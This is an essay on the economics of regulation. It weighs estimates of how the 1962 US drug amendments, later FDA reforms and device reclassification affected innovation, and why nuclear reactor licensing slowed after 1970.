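They also left out American discoveries sold in Britain. To measure each country's R&D productivity, they counted only the NCEs that industry laboratories in that country had discovered and that companies had introduced there. They classified laboratories by location, regardless of ownership, so a drug from Pfizer's British laboratory counted as British, and one from the American laboratory of the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche counted as American.

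### The comparison by hand

The table gives their results, with productivity in NCEs per million dollars of research at 1963 prices. The index sets each country's productivity in 1966–70 at 100.

| Years | US productivity | US index | UK productivity | UK index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 594 | 0.408 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 138 | 0.232 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 100 | 0.144 | 100 |
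| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 74 | 0.061 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, American productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 and British productivity by a factor of 2.8. If American productivity would have fallen only as much as British productivity without the 1962 amendments, then the amendments reduced it by a factor of about 2.1 (5.9 divided by 2.8).

Companies in Britain, which required no proof of efficacy, were getting barely a third as many drugs from each unit of research spending as they had less than a decade earlier. A decline this large is the strongest evidence against Peltzman's assumption that the US law caused the whole shortfall.

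The timing of the decline supports the view that the drug law caused part of it. American productivity fell mostly at once, and its level in 1962–66 was less than a quarter of that in 1960–61. British productivity fell much more gradually. Depletion should be gradual, so it cannot easily explain a sudden drop in only one country.

The last row of the table makes the result less secure. From 1960–61 to 1970–74, American productivity fell by a factor of 8.0 and British productivity by a factor of 6.7, so the American decline was only 1.2 times the British one. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's Medicines Act of 1971 caused its steep fall in the 1970s, which would make the later years useless as a control. But the act can explain only part of the fall. They estimate that British productivity fell by about 15 percent a year during the 1960s. At that rate, the index would have been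 about 55 in 1970–74. It was actually 42, so the extra fall was only a factor of 1.3.

British productivity therefore ended up falling nearly as much as American productivity, mostly because it kept falling at its old rate while the American decline slowed. The 1962 amendments may have brought forward a decline that would have happened anyway. In that case the multiple of about 2 would be right for the late 1960s but too high for the lasting effect. Alternatively, American rules may have increasingly raised British companies' costs, which would make the later comparison misleading.

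### The regression estimates

Grabowski and colleagues next put the British trend into an equation like Baily's. They no longer needed his unreliable measure of past discoveries, because the British decline stood in for depletion, caution after thalidomide and better testing together. Their first version was:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85 D − 0.10 T₁ − 0.15 T₂

As before, N/E is R&D productivity and D is the dummy variable for regulation. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and then stops, and T₂ counts the years after 1960. The economists estimated three of the four numbers from American data for 1954–1974. They took the fourth, −0.15, from the British decline of 1960–70 and imposed it on the American equation.

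The coefficient on D is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.22. This gives a cost multiple of e^0.85, or 2.3, and a range of about 1.5 to 3.6 at two standard errors either way. The range does not include the uncertainty in the British trend.

The coefficient on T₁ suggests that American productivity was already falling by about 10 percent a year before 1960, although the estimate is imprecise. When Grabowski and colleagues also estimated the post-1960 trend from American data, they got a decline of about 9 percent a year. On these estimates, American productivity fell at about the same rate before and after the law, with one large drop in between. Using the faster British rate instead attributes more of the total decline to other causes and less to the law.

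They then tried replacing D with the FDA's average approval time for a drug, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967. They also let the delay between research spending and a finished drug grow from 2.5 years in the 1950s to 8 years in the 1970s, instead of assuming it was always 5 years.

| Measure of regulation | Delay from research to sale | Trend in productivity | Cost multiple |
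|---|---|---|---|
| One shift in 1962 | 5 years | Constant rate of decline | 2.34 |
| One shift in 1962 | 5 years | Decline slows over time | 2.36 |
| FDA approval time | 5 years | Decline slows over time | 1.86 |
| One shift in 1962 | Rising from 2.5 to 8 years | Decline slows over time | 2.16 |
| FDA approval time | Rising from 2.5 to 8 years | Decline slows over time | 1.83 |

They summarize the range as 1.8 to 2.3. They conclude that the amendments probably at least doubled the cost of a new drug, which is slightly stronger than this range supports, since two of the five estimates are below 2. The estimates that use approval time may be too low, because that measure includes only approved drugs and misses the cost of those that failed in testing. The estimates with a growing delay probably also leave out some of the law's effect, because regulation was one reason the delay grew.

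Grabowski and colleagues say that regulation accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost per drug. This share is easy to misread because the causes multiply. Other causes raised the cost by a factor of 2.8 and the law by a factor of 2.1, for a total factor of 5.9. Effects that multiply are usually divided up on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 1.8 is 33 percent of the total and a factor of 2.3 is 47 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the share at about half, but it mistakenly describes the threefold and sixfold declines in productivity as declines in the number of drugs.

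The law probably accounted for a larger share of the missing drugs than of the rise in cost, because research budgets grew severalfold, which would have offset much of the decline in productivity that had other causes. If companies would have spent the same on research without the law, and the multiple applies to all new drugs sold in the United States, there would have been 29 to 37 NCEs a year in 1963–70 instead of 16. The law would then have prevented 13 to 21 drugs a year, compared with Peltzman's estimate of 25. His forecast of 41 NCEs a year may therefore have been about 10 to 40 percent too high, a smaller error than his critics' arguments might suggest.

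### Which way the errors run

Grabowski and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that would make the effect of the law look small. Most importantly, they treated the British decline as if regulation had played no part in it, even though Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963. They estimated that British productivity dropped by about 30 percent that year, but with only eleven yearly observations they could not distinguish the drop from chance. If the drop was real and the new reviews caused it, British productivity would have fallen by a factor of only about 2.0 without them, and the American multiple would be about 3.0 instead of 2.1.

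American rules also raised costs for British companies, which developed many drugs partly for the American market. This too would steepen the British decline and make the American law look less harmful. Grabowski and colleagues hoped the effect was minor, because British companies often licensed their drugs to American companies, which then paid for development in the United States.

Other errors could make the estimate too high. The British data include only two years before 1962, and Britain's much smaller industry produced few drugs in any one year, so chance could noticeably affect the figures for those years. The multiple worked out by hand is 2.1, but it would be 1.7 if true British productivity in 1960–61 was 25 percent higher than measured, and 2.8 if it was 25 percent lower. The regression depends less on those two years. When Grabowski and colleagues began the British trend in 1961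 or 1962, it was still 15 or 16 percent a year.

The two countries also started from different positions. In 1960–61 British companies were getting about 1.8 times as many drugs per dollar of research as American companies. Differences in quality explain some of this. A British study of drugs introduced from 1958 to 1970 found that American discoveries sold somewhat better worldwide, although experts rated the two countries' drugs about equal in medical importance. British companies may also have had more of the easy discoveries still ahead of them. If so, American companies would have run short of them first, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting difference to the law. The British catch-up in the 1970s fits this explanation but does not prove it.

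Another problem is that the American figures include only drugs introduced in the United States. Companies increasingly launched their American discoveries abroad, and some never reached the American market. Grabowski and Vernon found that seven of the 45 American discoveries introduced in Britain from 1966 to 1971 were not on sale in the United States, nor were 12 of the 28 introduced there from 1972 to 1974. The multiple therefore somewhat overstates how much harder it became to invent a drug, because it also reflects the difficulty of getting one approved in the United States.

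It is hard to say which errors were larger. Britain's safety reviews and the effect of American rules on British companies both certainly existed, and they suggest a multiple above 2. The possibility that American companies had used up their opportunities sooner is more speculative, but it would matter more for the long run. Grabowski and Vernon reasonably called the comparison one of the closest things available to a natural experiment. It is a much better test than a forecast from American data alone, but it compares only two countries.

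### Wiggins and the 1970s

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, Steven Wiggins (1979) examined the fall in new drugs around 1962 by therapeutic class, meaning a group of drugs for similar purposes. He concluded that the results strongly supported the view that factors other than regulation had set off the decline.

In the same thesis, Wiggins estimated how regulation affected the number of new drugs in the 1970s. He estimated its effect on how many drugs companies got from a given amount of research, then its effect on how much research they did, and combined the two. He also studied these effects in a 1981 article, *Product Quality Regulation and New Drug Introductions*, and a 1983 article on research spending. Gieringer and the Office of Technology Assessment both give his result as a reduction in new drugs of about 60 percent,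 and the Office adds that the effect did not appear until the 1970s.

This is the same percentage as in Peltzman's study, but it measures something different. Peltzman compared the years after 1962 with a forecast based on the years before. Wiggins used only data from the 1970s, so his estimate does not depend on what companies would have discovered if the conditions of the 1950s had continued. But comparing classes can mislead if regulators are strictest about the kinds of drug that are hardest to develop, because some of the effect of scientific difficulty will then look like an effect of regulation.

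Wiggins's 60 percent estimate is also compatible with the doubling of costs that Grabowski and colleagues found, which measures only the change in research productivity. Halving productivity would halve the number of new drugs if research spending stayed the same. If regulation also made research less profitable and companies spent 20 percent less than they otherwise would have, the number would fall by 60 percent. Grabowski and colleagues expected lower returns to reduce research spending. They cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research had dropped from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced in 1966–72, and they thought that much of the adjustment in spending was still to come.

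Wiggins's two findings are also compatible, since other causes could have started the decline in the early 1960s and regulation could have kept the number of new drugs low afterward. But his account of the 1960s conflicts with that of Grabowski and colleagues. He found that the main causes of the initial decline lay outside regulation, while they found a large American drop beginning in 1962 that Britain did not share. A jump in FDA review times, American doctors' reaction to thalidomide and the exhaustion of particular drug classes could all have contributed to that drop. None of the studies can measure very precisely how much each contributed.

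The drug industry commissioned a narrower estimate. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association and nine of its members listed FDA regulations that they considered unnecessary, and the economist Ronald Hansen estimated that these reduced R&D productivity by 20 to 30 percent, a cost multiple of about 1.25 to 1.4. The sponsors had an interest in a high figure. The estimate covers only some of the rules, so it does not conflict with a multiple of about 2 for all of them. In 1993, after reviewing these and other studies, the Office of Technology Assessment accepted that stricter regulation had raised the cost of new drugs and the time needed to develop them, but considered the size of the increase unclear.

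### Large and small companies

Economic historians have been more inclined to explain the industry's development by its technology and earlier laws. In *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry*, Temin (1978) traced the industry's modern structure to the discovery of sulfanilamide and penicillin between the world wars and to the drug regulation of the late 1930s. In other work, he reasoned that if regulation kept out new competitors, the industry should have ended up with fewer, larger and more profitable companies. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that he found larger companies in the 1950s and 1960s, but little consolidation and no great rise in profits. He gave more weight to technological opportunity and to the weakness of patents, which let rivals sell similar drugs.

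Grabowski and Vernon's figures support Temin on sales but not on innovation. The four largest companies had about 26 percent of all drug sales in both 1957–61 and 1967–71. Between those periods, their share of new-drug sales rose from 24 to 49 percent, and the number of companies introducing at least one NCE fell from 51 to 23. Large companies could spread the cost of approval over more products. They could also test drugs abroad first and repeat the trials in the United States only for the promising ones.

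According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Thomas, one of the three economists behind the 1978 comparison with Britain, found in 1990 that the rules added between 1960 and 1980 had reduced innovation in small American companies, while innovation in larger ones had largely followed the same course as in British companies. If that is right, a cost multiple of about 2 would be an average of two different effects. Regulation would have had little effect on large companies' ability to innovate, and much of the loss would have come from small companies that introduced fewer new drugs or stopped introducing them altogether.

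## Delays in drug approval, and what happened when rules were eased

The comparison with Britain suggests that the 1962 amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, but it does not show which requirements were responsible. The table separates four changes: longer reviews, more expensive development, more failures in trials, and fewer companies introducing new drugs.

| | Before the amendments | After |
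|---|---|---|
| Average time for the FDA to approve a drug | 7 months (to 1961) | 27 months (from 1967) |
| Cost of developing a new drug, not adjusted for inflation (Gieringer) | $1.2–2.4 million (early 1960s) | $24 million (1976) |
| Share of drugs entering human trials that reached the market | about 1 in 3 (1950s) | fewer than 1 in 10 (1970s) |
| Companies introducing at least one NCE | 51 (1957–61) | 23 (1967–71) |

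Trials took much longer than the FDA's review. By 1976, nearly nine years passed between a drug's application to start human trials and its final approval, with about six years spent on trials and two and a half on review. These figures come from *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, a 1979 article by Wardell, a University of Rochester pharmacologist and one of the FDA's main critics. Wardell also found that companies were moving early trials abroad. Up to 1969, they first tested about 10 percent of American-discovered drugs in other countries, and by the late 1970s the share may have been as high as 45 percent.

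Later governments eased some of these burdens and left others in place. The results give some idea of which ones mattered most.

### The drug lag

By the late 1960s, doctors abroad were prescribing drugs that American doctors could not yet get, a gap critics called the drug lag. Wardell and another pharmacologist, Louis Lasagna, documented it in a 1974 comparison with Britain. In a later update covering nine areas of medicine from January 1962 to March 1979, Wardell found that three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs introduced in both countries, about twice as many came first to Britain as to the United States.

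Some of the delayed drugs were American discoveries. The United States was the 39th country to get the antibiotic cephalexin, which an American company had developed. From 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while several appeared in Britain.

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that drugs took an average of 34 months to go from application to approval, although the law allowed six, Wardell reports. According to Gieringer, it also found that regulators in four of five foreign countries were 6 to 18 months faster than the FDA. Slow review therefore explains only part of the longest lags. The epilepsy drug valproate arrived in the US six years later than in Britain, and most of a gap that long must have come from longer trials or from companies applying late.

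FDA officials replied that the lag protected Americans from dangerous drugs, or that it did little harm because adequate substitutes were available. Their example was practolol, a heart drug with serious side effects. Wardell thought it a poor choice and estimated that practolol could have saved at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors had given it to the right heart attack patients. The arthritis drug Oraflex is better evidence for the FDA's view. The agency approved it quickly in the early 1980s, partly on foreign data, and it came off the market after proving toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients.

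### Delayed drugs and missing drugs

Patients go without a drug's benefits while it is delayed. Gieringer's rule of thumb is that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay results in 1,000 lives lost. If the drug is never developed, that loss recurs every year until an equally good treatment becomes available.

Delays also differ from missing drugs in that they reduce the number of new drugs a year only while they are getting longer. Suppose companies would have introduced 41 drugs a year without the law, as Peltzman forecast. Lengthening the review from 7 to 27 months postpones 20 months' worth of drugs, or about 68. Once reviews stop getting longer, 41 drugs a year reach the market again, each 20 months late. Peltzman's shortfall for 1963–70 was 25 drugs a year, or 200 in all. Slower review can therefore explain about a third of it, and none of the shortfall after 1967, when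 average review times stopped rising. Longer trials would also have postponed drugs, but would have reduced the yearly number only while trials kept getting longer.

Delay can also keep companies from developing a drug at all, because it reduces the profit they can expect. Gieringer describes "orphan drugs", potentially useful medicines that companies did not bring to the American market because approval would have cost more than the drugs could earn.

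### Patent-term restoration

Longer trials and reviews used up more of a drug's 17-year patent. Wardell found that the average patent life left at approval fell from 13.8 years in 1966 to 8.9 years in 1977.

In 1984 the Hatch-Waxman Act restored some of this time. Hemphill and Sampat explain that a company can extend one patent per drug by the FDA's full review period plus half the time spent on trials. The extension cannot exceed five years, and the extended patent cannot run for more than 14 years after approval.

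A drug with six years of trials and two and a half years of review would qualify for a 5.5-year extension, which the cap reduces to 5. Adding those 5 years to the 1977 average of 8.9 gives 13.9, almost exactly the 1966 average. Most companies got less. Of the 826 drugs with new active ingredients approved from 1985 to 2020 in Hemphill and Sampat's data, 69 percent received an extension, which averaged about three years. One of the limits shortened more than half of the extensions.

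Even a full patent extension would not make up for the delay, because the sales come later. If investors require a return of 11 percent a year, a 20-month delay reduces the value of a drug's future profits by about 16 percent, even if the drug keeps the same number of years under patent. The extension also does not refund the cost of trials or help the patients who had to wait.

The formula also leaves companies with less protection for drugs that need long trials. Hemphill and Sampat found that these drugs still have less time on the market before generic competition, and they cite evidence that this draws investment in cancer research away from them.

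The same act made it much easier to sell generic copies of drugs approved after 1962. That reduced a new drug's profits once its patent expired or a rival successfully challenged the patent, so the act's net effect on research is unclear.

### User fees and faster reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is a clearer test of what happens when reviews get faster. Companies agreed to pay a fee for each application, starting at $100,000 for one with clinical data, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, though the standard of evidence did not change. By 1997, the FDA was to complete 90 percent of ordinary reviews within 12 months and 90 percent of priority reviews within six.

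Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied 662 approved drugs submitted between October 1979 and September 2002. Approval times were already falling by about 1.7 percent a year before the user fee law, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the law's effect. After accounting for drug type and priority status, they estimated that approval times fell by about an additional 7.6 percent a year in the law's first five years and 3.6 percent a year in the next five.

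They estimate that the average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have fallen only to 20.4 months, so the law accounts for about 62 percent of the improvement.

This is good evidence that the law made approvals faster. The change was large and began when the law did, and the obvious mechanism is the fees, which covered 47 percent of the cost of reviewing drugs by 2002. It is less certain how much of the speedup the law caused, because no comparable group of drugs stayed under the old system. When Berndt and colleagues added measures of how long the FDA had been without a confirmed commissioner, the law's estimated effect grew in most versions of their equation.

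Much of the delay in drug approval before 1992 came from too few reviewers and a lack of deadlines, which Congress could fix without weakening the efficacy rule. But the 1992 law had no appreciable effect on how long companies spent on clinical trials, which take longer than FDA review.

Faster decisions may have led to more safety problems. In *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. The drugs approved then had substantially different records of withdrawals, label changes and similar events from drugs approved at other times, which suggests that the deadlines affected the quality of decisions as well as their timing. Several other studies found no increase in withdrawals after the law, but the economist Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more reports of adverse reactions.

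### Whether faster review leads to more research

John Vernon and colleagues used the same law to study research spending at seven large American drug companies in the 1990s. According to *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019), they found that a 10 percent cut in approval time was associated with a 0.9 to 1.7 percent rise in spending. By 2002 approvals were about 30 percent faster than the earlier trend implied, so research spending would have been about 3 to 5 percent higher. The effect is small, and the estimate is based on only nine observations.

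Chorniy and colleagues, in a paper published by the free-market Mercatus Center, compared diseases instead of years. They calculated the average review time in each disease category for 171 drugs approved from 1999 to 2005, then counted the drugs under development in each category in 2006. An extra three months of review, on an average of 466 days, was associated with about one fewer drug in development, and the average category had about nine. A review about 20 percent longer was therefore associated with roughly 11 percent fewer drugs. Vernon's estimate would imply a change in spending of only 2 to 3 percent for the same delay.

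The comparison between diseases is weak evidence that delays discourage drug development. If the biology of a disease is poorly understood, companies will attempt fewer drugs for it and the FDA will need longer to judge them, even if the delay itself has no effect on companies. The FDA also gives faster reviews to drugs for serious conditions, where companies may be more eager to invest anyway. Chorniy and colleagues tried to account for these differences with data on deaths, illness, priority status and the number of pages in the FDA's reviews, but they acknowledge that the problem may remain.

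They also point out that the FDA's neurology division took nearly 600 days on average, while the cancer and antiviral divisions took under 200. An earlier study attributed much of this gap to differences in efficiency, which makes it more plausible that some of the delay had nothing to do with the science. But brain diseases are also hard to treat, and that may explain part of the gap.

If slow review discourages companies, they may move their projects to categories with faster review. The slow categories would then lose drugs to the fast ones, with little change in the total. This could be one reason Chorniy and colleagues found a much larger effect than Vernon did.

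### Medical devices moved to lighter review

Companies must still run trials when review is faster. Economists have studied medical devices to see what happens when a regulator also requires less evidence. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. A company must usually support a Class III device with clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million according to one survey of mostly young companies. For a Class II device, it usually only has to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, at a cost of about $24 million. Most Class I devices need only registration.

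The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves as natural experiments. He matched each type that the FDA moved with types that stayed in their class and had similar numbers of patents and new products before the move. He then measured how far the two groups diverged. He also tried two other comparison groups, devices for similar conditions and devices that the FDA moved later.

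After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140 to 337 percent relative to the comparison groups. For each type of device, the number of companies submitting their first device rose from only one every ten years to about seven, an increase of 600 percent. The largest increases in innovation came from smaller companies with less experience of the FDA. This fits the evidence from drugs that the 1962 amendments hurt small companies most.

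Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually over several years. Some of the early submissions were probably existing products that companies had held back because of the cost of approval, but the slow rise in patents suggests companies also started new research.

Moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects. Patenting rose by about 62 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Entry by new companies rose by 72 percent, and the prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent.

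This is the strongest evidence that easing a rule can cause more innovation, because companies found the moves hard to predict and the two groups had followed similar trends for ten years beforehand. But only 12 device types moved from Class III to Class II, and the FDA chose them because they seemed relatively safe. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the study, the Brookings economist Fiedler doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices. They apply even less to a new drug with unknown risks.

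Rogers also found no significant increase in serious injuries after moves to Class II, and a decrease after moves to Class I. He attributes the decrease partly to lawsuits, because manufacturers lost a legal defense when their devices no longer needed FDA clearance. Fiedler raises a serious problem with the injury data. The FDA's database added new kinds of reports during the 1990s, shortly before many of the moves to Class I, so injuries before and after the moves are hard to compare. The finding on innovation does not depend on this database.

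### Generics and the 2020 vaccines

Mulligan's study, which revisits Peltzman's work, finds that easier approval helps consumers. After Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and lowered the barriers to making them, many more generics entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan's model implies that this slightly reduces innovation, because the inventor of a new drug can expect more competition later, but that consumers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the reduced innovation.

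The other case is the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Mulligan estimates that its net benefits were unprecedented, because the vaccines improved health and changed the course of the economy. This shows how much harm a delay can do in an emergency. The case is a poor guide to ordinary drugs, because very few have brought such large benefits so quickly.

### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

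The 1962 amendments require "investigations", in the plural, and for decades the FDA took this to mean at least two successful trials. Wardell describes a 1970s study at 14 clinics in which a drug lowered the death rate for a form of encephalitis from 70 percent to less than 30 percent. This counted as only one trial, but the FDA found a way around its rule rather than require a second, in which some patients would have received a placebo.

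Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and another senior official, Vinay Prasad, made this the default for new drugs (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*). In June, the FDA issued revised draft guidance that made the one-trial standard central to planning drug development, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

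Makary and Prasad predicted a "surge" in drug development but cited no evidence, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. BioCentury considers a surge unlikely in *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026). According to the medical journal AJMC, the change matters mainly for drugs for common diseases, because the FDA was already approving many cancer and rare-disease drugs based on one trial. Any effect on the number of new drugs will take years to appear.

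The policy's future is also uncertain. Makary announced the one-trial default in a journal article. He resigned in May 2026, and the agency has since retreated from policies he announced in such articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

The FDA also tried much faster reviews in a pilot program announced in June 2025, which gave selected drugs a voucher for a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Companies had developed these products before the program existed, and at least one was a higher dose of a drug already on sale. The pilot shows that the FDA can decide quickly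 on a few favored applications, but it doesn't show that faster reviews produce more drugs.

Critics said the program favored companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS's *DIA* reports. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. The health department denies this and says the pilot continues.

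Meanwhile the FDA has lost many of the staff it needs to review drugs in the normal time. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before. If the experience of the 1990s is a guide, these losses could slow reviews even as the agency asks for less evidence.

### The recovery in new drugs

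In 1979 Wardell predicted that the number of American-discovered drugs reaching the market would fall substantially from about 1984. Instead, the total number of new drugs rose. Gieringer reported that by 1985 approvals had reached their highest level since the early 1960s. The table shows yearly averages, the last three of which are calculated from totals in the two studies named.

| Period | New drugs per year | Source |
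|---|---|---|
| 1951–62 | 19 | FDA |
| 1963–70 | 13 | FDA |
| Submitted October 1979–August 1992 | 25 | Berndt and colleagues |
| Submitted September 1992–September 2002 | 34 | Berndt and colleagues |
| Approved 1985–2020 | 23 | Hemphill and Sampat |

Berndt and colleagues counted drugs by the date of application, so the increase they found does not just reflect the FDA clearing its backlog. But they included biologics (medicines made from living cells), which Hemphill and Sampat's lower figure seems to leave out. By either count, the yearly number eventually recovered to more than the FDA's figure for the years before the amendments, but it stayed well below the 42 a year that Peltzman counted for those years using a broader list.

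The number of new drugs recovered while the efficacy rule was still in force, so the rule did not keep that number permanently low. The recovery began before the user fees and before patent-term restoration could have had much effect, so those measures cannot have started it, though they may have helped later.

The number of new drugs recovered because companies were spending far more on research, but R&D productivity did not recover. In the late 1970s Hansen put the cost of a new drug at $54 million, and recent estimates cited by Hemphill and Sampat exceed $1.5 billion. Consumer prices rose only about four- to fivefold in between, so the real cost rose roughly sixfold, although the estimates used different methods.

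The amendments cannot easily explain this later rise in cost, since Congress had if anything relaxed the efficacy rule. The FDA may, however, have demanded more evidence under the same wording. The rule could still have been holding back innovation despite the recovery. If it still doubled the cost of each drug, the same research spending would have produced about twice as many drugs without it.

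## Why nuclear licensing took longer after 1970

Utilities that applied for a reactor construction permit in 1970 waited nearly three times as long, on average, as those that applied in 1966. Those that applied in 1973 still waited about twice as long as the 1966 applicants. Cohen reviewed the published decisions in these cases and concluded that most of the delay came from the regulators' own doubts about whether reactors were safe. Supporters of nuclear power often blamed members of the public who used the hearings to hold plants up.

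### The steps in a construction-permit case

*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a Congressional Budget Office paper, describes the licensing procedure of the late 1970s. The utility filed an application with a preliminary safety report, an environmental report and information for the antitrust review. The regulator's staff checked that the application was complete, then began the safety review. They sent the utility two rounds of questions, usually several hundred in all, and wrote their own evaluation of the plant.

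The evaluation went to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent board of 15 nuclear experts. The committee met in public and gave its opinion of the plant's safety in a letter to the agency.

Meanwhile, other staff members had to review the plant's effects on the environment and judge whether the region would need the electricity. From 1974, a utility that passed this review could receive a limited work authorization, which allowed it to prepare the site and build whatever did not involve the reactor while the safety review continued.

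The case then went to a public hearing before a three-member licensing board. Neighbors, environmental groups and state governments could ask to take part as "intervenors". A serious challenge required lawyers and expert witnesses and, by an estimate Cohen cites, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Before the hearing, the board threw out objections that did not concern the particular plant. In one extreme case, intervenors listed 223 objections and the board agreed to hear about a dozen.

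Either side could take the board's decision to an appeal board, then to the agency's commissioners and finally to the courts. The dispute over the Bailly plant in Indiana reached the Supreme Court.

Engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of a typical reactor when the regulator's staff reviewed it for a construction permit, according to Ehrlich. The regulator reviewed the rest of the design during construction.

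### Waiting times and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

The table gives average waits for a construction permit. Cohen grouped cases by the year the utility applied, and Ehrlich by the year the agency issued the permit.

| Year | Applications (Cohen) | Months waited by that year's applicants (Cohen) | Months waited for permits issued that year (Ehrlich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 1967 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
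| 1968 | 12 | 23 | 14 |
| 1969 | 11 | 28.4 | 18 |
| 1970 | 17 | 37.7 | 20 |
| 1971 | 12 | 34.5 | 21 |
| 1972 | 6 | 24.2 | 35 |
| 1973 | 24 | 26.8 | 34 |

The large jump in Ehrlich's figures, from 21 months in 1971 to 35 in 1972, follows a court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC, which then licensed reactors, had until recently considered only radiation, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971). Local opponents of the plant sued, arguing that the agency's new rules fell well short of what the act required.

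In July 1971, the D.C. Circuit sided with the challengers in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, ruling that courts could make agencies follow the procedures in the National Environmental Policy Act. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to look for environmental problems itself at every stage, rather than "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for someone to raise them at a hearing. It also had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm instead of relying on other agencies' standards. The ruling also covered plants that the AEC had approved before 1970 but that were not yet operating.

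The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to write environmental reviews for plants that were being licensed or already under construction. It chose not to appeal the ruling. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry meeting that October not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's battles.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) reports an average wait of 14 months for permits that the AEC issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for applications filed afterward.

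The contrast between 14 and 40 months exaggerates the ruling's effect, because sorting cases by whether the permit came before the ruling separates quick ones from slow ones. If two utilities applied in January 1970 and one got its permit in 15 months and the other in 30, the first would count as "before the ruling" and the second as "pending", even if the ruling affected neither. The 33-month average for later applicants is a better guide to how long licensing took under the new rules.

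Waits were already growing before the ruling, as Benson acknowledges. In Ehrlich's figures, the average doubled from 10 months for permits issued in 1967 to 20 months for those issued in 1970. Cohen attributes the longer waits of the 1968 applicants to the ruling, but it can explain only part of the increase. Those applicants waited 23 months on average, so many would have received their permits in 1970, a year before the ruling.

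Some claims also overstate the ruling's immediate effect. Benson quotes a history of the industry as saying that licensing "came to a standstill for 18 months". That period would include all of 1972, but by Ehrlich's count the agency issued 14 construction permits that year, as many as in 1970.

A heavier workload explains part of the slowdown, since the agency faced a surge of applications and the backlog of environmental reviews at the same time. But the number of applications cannot be the main reason, because utilities filed 25 in 1967 and 24 in 1973, and the second group waited twice as long. The staff were spending more time on each case because reactors were getting larger and the first ones to operate were revealing new problems. A staff member told Cohen that the agency now knew more about "what can go wrong" and so had more to check.

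### Which objections added time

Cohen studied 116 reactors for which utilities sought permits between 1966 and 1974. She divided the intervenors' objections into six types and recorded what happened to each. She then used a regression to estimate how much longer a case took when intervenors raised a given type of objection, compared with other applications from the same year.

| Type of objection | Months added | Standard error | Rejected or set aside |
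|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in an accident | 11.2 | 3.5 | 18 of 18 |
| Quality control, evacuation and security plans | 7.1 | 3.2 | 14 of 14 |
| Form and scope of the environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 | 21 of 25 |
| Safety in normal operation | 0.5 | 3.3 | 20 of 24 |
| Specific environmental harm, such as heated water | −2.2 | 2.9 | 14 of 22 |
| Procedure, such as claims of bias | −3.7 | 2.9 | 21 of 40 |

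Intervenors rarely won. The regulator rejected or set aside 87 of their 103 non-procedural objections. (Benson counts 89 from the same data.) Most of the successes were small, such as an order to monitor something or run more tests. Cohen's thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), describes the only four major ones. In two cases the utility had to build cooling towers. The third was Calvert Cliffs, and in the fourth the AEC agreed to consider whether energy conservation could make a plant in New York State unnecessary. The board approved that plant anyway, but the utility soon postponed it for a year because demand for electricity had fallen.

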